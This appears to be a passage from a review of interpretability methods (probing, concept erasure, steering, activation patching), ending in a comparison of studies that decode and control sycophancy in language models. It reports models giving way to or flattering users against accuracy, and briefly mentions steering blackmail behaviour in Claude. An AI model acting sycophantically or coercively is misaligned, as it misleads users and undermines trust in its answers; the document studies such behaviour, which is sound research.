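| Calm, capitals | 5 | (0, 1) | No |
| Calm, no capitals | 45 | (0, 0) | No |

A probe that reads the second number detects capitals with 100% accuracy and predicts with 90% accuracy whether the model apologises. But if we set the second number to 0 in every conversation, the model still apologises 50 times. If we set the first number to 0, it never apologises.

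In a real model, researchers don't know in advance what each number in the hidden state represents, so they have to estimate a direction from data. Customers who write in capitals have an average hidden state of (0.9, 1), and the others average (0.1, 0). The difference between these averages, (0.8, 1), is meant to be a direction for capitals but is largely a direction for anger. Adding it to a calm customer's hidden state of (0, 0) gives (0.8, 1) and the model apologises, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model responds to capitals.

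Logistic regression with a weak penalty would find (0, 1) instead, and adding that vector changes nothing. The difference of averages would also be (0, 1) if the data contained 25 conversations of each kind. Matched training data therefore matter even more for interventions than for accuracy.

### Information the task doesn't need

Trained networks also hold information their task doesn't require, as the experiment in Belinkov's review suggested. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it was useless for the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

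A probe could tell past from present tense with 82.9% accuracy when one network had been trained on mixed tenses, and with 82.8% accuracy when that network had been trained on the past tense alone. Across four networks and three properties (tense, whether the subject was singular, and whether the object was singular), holding the property constant in the network's training data never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points.

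Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random vectors and trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy for tense in the same network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

These were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. The automatic tense filter also agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so it probably missed some present-tense sentences. Still, the problem should be at least as common in chat models, because their pretraining covers almost every kind of text and they have learned many distinctions that don't matter in a given conversation.

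### Erasing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the information a probe finds and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. For a yes-or-no concept with probe direction w, the removal is

h̃ = h − [(h · w) / ‖w‖²] w

This leaves the hidden state with no component along w. A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.

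They erased six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it did so 94% of the time, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict. These are four of the six properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
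|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can easily find the start of a phrase, yet erasing that information doesn't lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to establish much. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. The effect also depends on the task, since erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when BERT had to predict masked words.

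#### Equal-size controls

The last row of the table shows why an erasure should be compared with removing the same number of random directions. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage as removing the ones for grammatical relations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three. They also tried mean projection, which removes the differences between category averages, and LEACE, a more precise method. Both remove only about one direction per category. For broad parts of speech, INLP lowered word prediction by 21 points, mean projection by 7, and LEACE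 by 4. Removing as few directions at random as the latter two methods do had almost no effect. All three methods suggest that BERT uses parts of speech, but their estimates of how much it relies on them vary fivefold.

As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs after the erasure and retrained the final step. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. Performance recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

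#### What LEACE removes

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average hidden state. "Better" here means a lower convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises. Erasing a concept from linear classifiers therefore only requires making the averages equal, and LEACE does this while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label, its formula reduces to

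r(h) = h − sθ, where s = [(Σ⁻¹θ) · (h − μ)] / [(Σ⁻¹θ) · θ]

Here θ is the difference between the averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. LEACE measures how much of the concept is present along the direction Σ⁻¹θ but subtracts it along θ.

In the toy model, erasing capitals by simply projecting out θ = (0.8, 1) moves the hidden state of an angry customer who writes in capitals from (1, 1) to about (0.12, −0.10), and 45 of the 50 apologies disappear. In LEACE, the tilted direction is (0, 1) and s is the hidden state's second number minus 0.5. This moves the same customer to (0.6, 0.5) and a calm customer who doesn't use capitals to (0.4, 0.5), and all 50 apologies remain. Both methods make the averages equal, but only LEACE gives the right answer about what the model uses.

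However, even LEACE changed the first number. Anger predicts capitals, so no method can remove every linear trace of capitals and leave anger unchanged. If the model apologised more warmly when the first number was higher, its replies would have changed even under LEACE. This is a serious problem for social concepts, which tend to occur together. Erasing "the user is being persuaded" will also disturb friendliness and agreement wherever they occur with persuasion.

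It's also easy to misjudge whether an erasure has worked. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still separate two groups, as measured by AUROC, when their averages are equal. After LEACE in the toy model, the first number is still higher for a customer who writes in capitals than for one who doesn't in 81% of pairs.

#### Necessity

If erasing a direction harms the output and a random erasure of equal size doesn't, the erased direction contained something *necessary* for the output. *LEACE* provides the clearest example. It erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, one layer after another. In LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would have overstated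 how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

An erasure that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Suppose the toy model also stored the customer's anger at an earlier token and apologised if either copy was above 0.5. Erasing one copy would then change nothing, even though the model relies on anger for every apology. The methods above also remove only linear information, so later layers may still use the concept in a non-linear form.

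### Steering and its controls

With v as the concept direction, steering changes the hidden state to

h′ = h + αv

Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations tests *sufficiency*, meaning whether more of it is enough to change the output when the text stays the same. The result depends on the strength α, which the researcher chooses, and a large α can put the model into states that never occur without the intervention.

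Suppose the toy model also apologised whenever the second number exceeded 3. No conversation produces a value above 1, so this rule never applies. But steering along (0, 1) with α = 5 would make the model apologise to everyone. This effect would be real, but it wouldn't help explain why the model apologises in ordinary conversations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steering takes hidden states outside the set that any prompt can produce. A small step outside this set may still be harmless, so the blackmail results in Claude, where a strength of 0.05 was enough, are more convincing than the changes in its preferences at 0.5.

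A failure to steer isn't good evidence that the information is unused, either. The model may hold other copies of the information, or the steering may be too weak or applied after the layers that use it. The concept may also lie along a curve. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a straight push from Monday leaves the circle instead of arriving at Tuesday.

Steering experiments need a comparison with random directions of the same length, since any large change to the activations can disrupt a model. They also need an *off-target control*, which checks that steering along the probe's direction doesn't change behavior unrelated to the concept.

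In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B logic problems such as whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice". The model said that every conclusion followed, so it failed on all the contradictions. Steering along the average difference between its successes and failures raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. But in an off-target control, the same steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on problems the model could already solve. Almost every success in their data had the same answer and every failure had the other, so steering made the model favour the word "contradiction" without repairing its reasoning.

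The test suggested earlier for persuasion has the same weakness. If adding the outcome probe's direction makes Llama answer "yes, she was persuaded", the direction may just make Llama more likely to say "yes" to any question. One could check this by also asking an unrelated question, such as whether the conversation took place in Paris.

The most common off-target effect is worse writing. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts per test in two Gemma models. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply full of the concept scored 0 if it ignored the request. By this measure, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changed hidden states. Differences of averages were among the best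 ways to detect a concept, but they can be mediocre for steering.

### Swapping values between matched inputs

*Activation patching* avoids having to choose a strength, because it takes the new value from another input. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe for probes, the researcher

1. picks a layer and a token, and two inputs that differ in the concept;
2. runs the first input and records its hidden state h₁;
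3. runs the second input and replaces its component along the probe direction w with the first input's;
4. lets the model continue and checks whether its output moves towards the first input's.

The replacement in step 3 is

h₂′ = h₂ + [((h₁ − h₂) · w) / ‖w‖²] w

If the output changes, swapping that component was enough to change it, using a value the model produces by itself. The resulting hidden state may still be unnatural, because part of it now comes from a different text. A null result has most of the same explanations as in steering, and whether the swap has an effect can depend on the choice of layer and token. Sahin and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty in their study of false beliefs by swapping the output of every attention head in turn.

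The two inputs should match in everything but the concept. In the toy model, suppose we swap the component along the contaminated direction (0.8, 1) from an angry customer who writes in capitals into a calm one who doesn't. The calm customer's first number rises from 0 to 0.88, and the model apologises. If both customers are calm and only one writes in capitals, the number rises to 0.49 and the model doesn't apologise. Matching gives the right result here, but only narrowly, so it can't fully make up for a bad direction.

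### Empathy and negotiation

Most of these methods come from research on grammar and facts. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) applied two of them to social behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B to test whether one direction could make the model more supportive, more open about feelings, or better at bargaining.

They first looked for the best place to intervene, using 64 short prompts with a fitting and an unfitting next word. After "The floods destroyed entire villages", for instance, a fitting reply begins "That's devastating". For each prompt they computed

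Δ = log p(fitting word) − log p(unfitting word)

and estimated how much Δ would change if a hidden state from the fitting run replaced the one from the unfitting run. The largest effects were in layers 2 to 4. They then subtracted the average hidden state of neutral replies from that of supportive ones, and added the result at the chosen layer. For the emotional tasks they changed only the last 15 tokens.

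Three people rated replies to text messages on a 1-to-5 scale. Overall, the steered replies averaged 3.53, compared with 2.54 for the unsteered model, 2.76 when the same vector went into every layer and token, and 2.20 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. On emotional quality alone, steering raised the average from 2.38 to 3.50. In simulated haggling over Craigslist listings, 37% of replies contained indirect requests with steering, compared with 24% with the prompt.

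This is a positive result for a social direction, and the human ratings make it more convincing than word counts would. But each condition had only 10 to 46 rated replies, and local steering differed significantly from prompting and from steering everywhere, but not from the unsteered model. Steering everywhere applies the vector at all 32 layers, so it differs from local steering in strength as well as location. None of the baselines used a random direction.

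The study also reports much larger gains over several turns and attributes them to steering effects that build up, but steering can't explain the increase. The share of positive replies rose from 33% in the baseline to about 78% whether both speakers were steered or neither was.

The steered replies failed in three ways:

- **Repetition.** The model copied its own previous message word for word.
- **Mismatch with the context.** When someone sent news about beach plans, the model invented an unrelated story about an encounter in a bar.
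- **Excessive warmth.** Told that someone was out sledding with roommates, the model replied, "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

Chebrolu and colleagues explain that a fixed vector sets the direction of a behaviour whether or not the behaviour is appropriate. Empathy is a response to another person's situation, so a direction that adds warmth regardless of the situation is closer to a tone of voice. The early layers also support this interpretation. In the sweeps described earlier, steering that early had almost no effect on joy or sadness, while here the search for a layer relied on single words such as "devastating" and "fine". The experiment shows that the direction can change the tone of Llama's responses, but not that Llama uses it to determine when someone needs comfort.

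### When reading and control come apart

The emotion vectors in Claude are the best evidence in this field that decodability can predict causal effects, because the vectors' correlations with Claude's preferences predicted the results of steering. Three other studies used the same methods on concepts that aren't social and found much weaker links between decodability and causal effects.

#### Truth

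Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B when the model was told to answer factual questions wrongly. The probe's direction as a whole was known to affect the model's answers, so they tested which parts of it had this effect. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which resembles the transcoders described earlier but rewrites the hidden state itself as a sum of a few active features. If fᵢ is a feature's activity and dᵢ its direction, the probe's score is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ), so a feature with a large w · dᵢ weighs heavily in the probe. The researchers ranked the features by this weight, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though about 2 would be expected by chance.

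They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features removed | Main experiment | Average of five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13% with 16 features, up to 27% with 54 | 10.5% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% | 5.9% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but it flipped fewer of the model's answers. So a feature's weight in the probe is a poor predictor of its effect on the model.

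The contrast between 27% and 6% somewhat overstates the difference, though. In the repeats, the shared features flipped less than twice as many answers as the probe-only ones. The shared features also had an advantage because the researchers had chosen them partly for their estimated effect on this answer. In a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Removing the features made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest, similar to the push towards "contradiction" in the logic problems.

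#### Medical reasoning

Liu looked at medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. That is a weak signal, since always guessing the more common kind of error would be right 66.7% of the time.

Liu then tried to correct the errors with 29 versions of linear steering on 1,273 questions, but none reliably improved accuracy. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). The same procedure could steer the model towards refusing requests, which shows that the code worked.

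The direction does affect the model's answers. Three steering conditions that Liu examined more closely changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but without improving accuracy. Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. Liu found that 88% of the signal lay along a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, so the failure signal may be entangled with computation the model needs. Correcting an answer is also a much stricter test than changing it, because a push towards "correct" doesn't specify which answer is correct.

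The erasure result is uncertain. Liu calls the method LEACE in the abstract, but it was a simple projection along the difference of averages, the same method that wrongly implicated capitals in the toy model. A variant that took the covariance into account lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. A small non-linear network trained to adjust the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure of linear steering doesn't show that no intervention would work.

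#### Paper losses and settled losses

People tend to take bigger risks after an unsettled loss than after a settled one, which economists call the *realization effect*. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) used 756 matched pairs of prompts to compute a direction in the representations of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, that separates settled outcomes from unsettled ones. The direction also separated them on new prompts, including some written by a different language model.

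They then steered the model while it chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength, but the average bet rose by 7 francs when they steered towards "settled" and by 12 when they steered equally hard towards "open". If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Within the matched pairs, a larger difference along the direction didn't predict a larger difference in bets either.

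As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each situation as settled or open. Steering toward "settled" slightly raised the share of "settled" answers, from 14% to 20%, and steering toward "open" lowered it to 12%. But even without steering, the model labelled only about 52% of situations correctly, so a probe could read a distinction that the model barely expressed when asked. This is consistent with the model not using the information, but they steered at only one layer and only at the last token, so the model might use the distinction elsewhere.

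### What "represents" should require

Researchers often say that a model "represents" a concept when a probe can decode it. The philosopher Harding's requirement that the system use the information is one of three criteria, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* discuss:

1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
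2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform a particular task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe tests whether hidden states carry information about a concept, and the interventions above test whether the model uses it. The third criterion is that a representation can be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the information in hidden states to the information smoke carries about fire. On the philosopher Dretske's view, smoke can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so that information can't be wrong.

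Errors are useful evidence of whether the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose a calm customer makes a sarcastic joke, the toy model's first number goes to 1, and the model apologises. The reply matches the number rather than the customer's mood, as we would expect if the number represents anger and is wrong this time. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when their dashboard classified a man as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

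One could run the same test on the persuasion probe, whose score rises when someone refuses to donate and then says a friendly goodbye. If Llama, asked at that point, also answered that the person had agreed to donate, the direction might represent persuasion but be wrong in this case. If Llama answered that the person had refused, the direction would more likely represent friendliness, and the probe would be mislabeled.

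*Representation in large language models* disputes these criteria, arguing that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general, and so less able to explain behaviour. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers redundant for its own purposes.

The experiments suggest that whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the task. Phrase boundaries weren't necessary for BERT to predict visible words, but they helped slightly with masked ones. The first objection is partly right, since a claim that holds for only one task doesn't explain much. But until someone has tested several tasks, it's safer to name the one that was tested.

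Misrepresentation may well be unnecessary in a definition, but it is a useful test for social concepts. Persuasion, friendliness and agreement usually occur together, and a model's mistakes are among the few cases where one occurs without the others.

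## Sycophancy: decoding and control compared

*Sycophancy* means giving way to or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Several groups have tried to both decode and control it, and their results seem to conflict.

Training a probe for sycophancy requires labels that distinguish it from correct agreement. If a user writes, "I believe 18 − 12 = 5. What do you think?", a model that can do the subtraction but answers 5 is being sycophantic. If the user had written 6 and the model had answered 6, it would also have agreed, but it would have been right. A probe for agreement would flag both replies.

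A change of answer is also a poor label for sycophancy, because some changes are corrections. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that when a scripted user challenged Gemma-3-4B's answers to factual questions, 21% of the answers went from right to wrong and 11% went from wrong to right.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

The subtraction example comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, in which Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied three behaviours. In *sycophantic agreement*, the model agrees with a user who is wrong; in *genuine agreement*, it agrees with a user who is right; and in *sycophantic praise*, it flatters the user ("You are brilliant"). They used sums and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had expressed a view, because a model that didn't know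 the answer could otherwise look sycophantic.

The direction for each behaviour was a difference of average activations at the end of the model's reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

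Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But a simpler account predicts the same geometry. Suppose the hidden state contains one number for whether the reply agrees with the user and another for whether the reply is true. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 0), genuine agreement (1, 1), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0). If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three gives

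sycophantic agreement: (1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3)

genuine agreement: (1, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3)

These directions are perpendicular, and on each one, its own behaviour scores higher than the other three. In an early layer that doesn't yet encode truth, both directions would be (2/3, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. The model could therefore produce the whole pattern by representing agreement and truth, without representing sycophancy.

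Even a single direction for agreement would have looked selective in both steering tests, one towards agreement and one away from it. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the most affected other behaviour by only 1.0. But the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so steering towards agreement could only increase agreement with false claims, and steering away from it could only reduce agreement with true ones.

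Their test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, avoids most of this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of the model's replies agreed with the user's misinformation. Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3% and changed genuine agreement by 0.2 points. Steering towards genuine agreement raised genuine agreement from 6.2% to 9.1% and sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can be steered separately, but the effects are small.

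### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, with Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. After each answer, a scripted user wrote, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answered again. The researchers trained separate probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the output of every attention head. In Gemma, probe accuracy reached 99.6% in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLPs. Only the probes on a small group of attention heads in the middle layers were accurate.

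They then steered against each probe's direction and measured how many initially correct answers became wrong.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

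Steering the heads clearly worked in Llama. In Gemma, the residual-stream probe was near-perfect, but steering along its direction did nothing useful. The result for Gemma's heads is less certain than it looks, because the percentages match a test set of only 164 questions. On a set that size, the improvement would be from 35 of 86 answers to 31 of 90. Steering the same heads also lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but hardly changed it on a science exam.

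The 99.6% probe accuracy may largely reflect how easy it is to recognise an apology. In the paper's example of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic conversation, the text is identical until the model's second answer, which opens with an apology in the sycophantic version. A probe can tell the two conversations apart only from that answer.

In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found influential attention heads without relying on probes. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, with and without a user's wrong opinion, and patched head outputs from one run into the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion reached the last token around layer 12, while the model retrieved its answer from layer 17 onwards. Ablating a few of the early heads that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy. In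 the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Ablating the heads barely lowered accuracy on questions without a stated opinion, but the test did not include questions where the user stated a correct opinion. If the heads carry the user's opinion whether or not it is correct, ablating them would also keep useful corrections from changing the model's answers.

### Scoring both sides of a topic

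Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this kind of side effect in Llama-3-8B. The model played a friend in casual conversation. The user stated a view and asked whether the model agreed, then did the same with the opposite view in a separate conversation. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is following the user. If it agrees that the Earth is round but not that it is flat, it has a stable position.

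A direction separating agreement from disagreement, read just before the reply, predicted whether the model would agree on new topics with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering towards disagreement cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had sided with both views, and by 14% on true statements, where agreement had started at about the same level. A test using only false claims would not have shown the drop on true statements.

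With a neutral prompt instead of the friendly one, the model hardly ever agreed with both sides, so there was little sycophancy to remove. With this prompt, the same direction reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

Buchan also found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces, meaning that the hidden states varied along different sets of directions. The steering direction overlapped about equally with both, so Buchan argues that the model's distinction is readable but not "writable" with this method. The claim that it is readable is doubtful, because the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, and the others were matters of fact, such as astronomy. Repeated trials of one prompt also gave the same hidden state before the reply, since only the sampling of the answer varied. The subspaces may therefore reflect differences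 in topic more than two kinds of agreement.

### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated sycophantic agreement about facts from sycophantic agreement about opinions. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the assistant either accepts the claim or doesn't. In the opinion conversations, the assistant first resists a strong opinion and then either endorses it or doesn't. The researchers read the hidden state at the end of the final reply and tested each probe on both types of conversation.

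| Training data | Gemma-3-12B: factual | Gemma-3-12B: opinion | Llama-3.1-8B: factual | Llama-3.1-8B: opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Half of each | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The scores are AUROCs. In Gemma, a probe for one type works well on the other, while in Llama it loses most of its advantage over guessing.

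The steering results showed the same pattern. Across the strengths tested, Gemma's rate of factual sycophancy varied by 68 points with the factual direction and 64 with the opinion direction. Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy varied by 59 points with the opinion direction but only 19 with the factual direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

A text baseline scored between 0.84 and 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had shortened each reply to the part that best showed whether the assistant gave in. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the probe scores that the two types differ in Llama.

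### Predicting whether a model will give way

Most of these probes are applied to a reply in which the model has already given way or held firm. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Adil (September 2026) tested whether the decision can be decoded before the model starts its second answer. They challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or other people's disagreement. Both models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in just over 40% of conversations.

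Their validation protocol addresses several ways in which a direction can look better than it is:

1. **Match within questions.** Some questions are easier to abandon than others. For each question with at least one flip to a wrong answer and one correct answer held, they subtracted the average "held" hidden state from the average "flipped" one. They then averaged these differences over all such questions.
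2. **Hold out whole questions.** Conversations about the same question are nearly identical, so they scored each question with a direction computed from the others.
3. **Shuffle the labels.** They repeated the procedure 20 times with outcomes shuffled within each question, to see what it finds when there is nothing to find.
4. **Run a positive control.** They used the same procedure to detect whether the user had pushed back at all.

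To pass, a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. The best layer scored 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama, so both failed. The positive control scored 1.000.

In an early pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81 on its own training data but 0.53 on held-out questions, which shows why the protocol matters. The positive control shows that the code works, but since the presence of an objection is obvious from the text, it doesn't show that 40 or 48 matched questions are enough to find a subtle signal.

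Because both directions failed, the researchers did not try to intervene. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Adil, November 2026) extended the test to eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters reached 0.70. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778, Qwen2.5-14B 0.720 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.710. Ablating the direction at every layer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0% but had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B.

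They infer that a direction's margin over the 0.70 threshold predicts whether ablating it has an effect. Three ablations are weak evidence for this. The third, on Qwen-1.5B's failed direction, changed the flip rate by −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −5.9 to +2.1 that includes an effect as large as Qwen-7B's. They also used that run as their negative control, instead of comparing Qwen-7B's direction with a random one in the same model.

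The matching also means that the wording of the objection always differed between a flip and a hold, because each conversation about a question used a different kind of pushback. Qwen-7B gave way to plain doubt but not to an emotional appeal on 49 questions, and the reverse on only 15, so a probe that merely recognised plain doubt would score above chance. As a check, the researchers computed a separate direction within each kind of pushback, and these directions were broadly similar (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen-7B). This makes it unlikely that the direction detects only the kind of pushback, but it may do so in part.

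### Explaining the disagreements

| Study | Model | Where the probe reads | Decoding | Effect of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | End of reply | AUROC above 0.97 | Sycophantic agreement changes by 16.6 points in controlled tests, 4.5 on TruthfulQA |
| Genadi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Apparently the second answer | 99.6% accuracy | Flips fall by 6.3 points with heads, none with residual stream |
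| Buchan | Llama-3-8B | Before reply | AUROC 0.81 | Agreement falls by 89% on sycophantic topics, 14% on true statements |
| Baez and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | End of reply | AUROC 0.98 factual, 0.93 opinion | Rates vary by 68 and 80 points |
| Baez and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | End of reply | AUROC 0.91 factual, 0.92 opinion | Rates vary by 22 and 59 points |
| Aamir and Adil, September | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B | Before reply | AUROC 0.58, 0.55 | Not tested |
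| Aamir and Adil, November | Qwen2.5-7B | Before reply | AUROC 0.78 | Flips fall by 4.8 points |
| Aamir and Adil, November | Llama-3.1-8B | Before reply | AUROC 0.71 | No detectable change |

The decoding scores depend mostly on the point at which the probe is applied. In the table, every probe with access to the reply scored above 0.9, and every probe applied earlier scored 0.81 or less. Whether the model has given way and whether it is about to are different labels, even though both papers might call the result a sycophancy probe. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' check on Llama-3.3-70B, moving the reading point two tokens back from the end of the reply lowered the AUROC on sums from 0.97 to 0.68.

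Model size can't explain this gap. Genadi and colleagues' probes did well in models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, a range in which Aamir and Adil found no usable direction, and both groups tested Llama-3.2-3B with similar objections. Size may still affect how well the decision can be read in advance, since the scores rose between 3 and 7 billion parameters in Qwen and between 3 and 8 billion in Llama. But Meta made the two smaller Llama models by pruning the 8-billion-parameter one, so they aren't independent evidence, and Qwen's score fell again at 14 billion.

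The choice of component does not explain the decoding gap either. Aamir and Adil scanned every attention head and found that heads were decodable roughly where the residual stream was. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best head scored 0.650, just below the score that shuffled labels could produce.

The choice of component probably does matter for steering. Only Genadi and colleagues compared attention heads with the residual stream in the same models. Steering heads worked better in both models, though convincingly only in Llama. Chen, Ying and colleagues' ablations point the same way. Scanning for heads from which sycophancy can be decoded can't contradict this, because it doesn't test the effect of changing them. But steering the residual stream can also work, as Baez and colleagues found in Gemma-3-12B.

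The two studies appear to conflict over selective steering mainly because they used different labels. Buchan subtracted activations for agreement from those for disagreement, whether or not the user was right. In the two-number example, this gives a direction for agreement alone, so steering along it must also affect agreement with true statements. Vennemeyer and colleagues' labels also depended on whether the statement was true, so their directions could separate agreement with true statements from agreement with false ones. The results are compatible, and both can be explained without a dedicated representation of sycophancy.

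The steering effects are hard to rank because the studies measure success differently. The table's figures for Baez and colleagues span the full range from steering towards sycophancy to steering away from it, while those for Genadi and colleagues cover only steering away. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and scored replies for traits such as validating the user, which can appear in a reply that contains no errors. Even small scoring choices can reverse a finding. In Qwen-1.5B, plain doubt caused more flips than emotional appeals did, but the order reversed when Aamir and Adil also counted replies that withdrew the answer without giving another.

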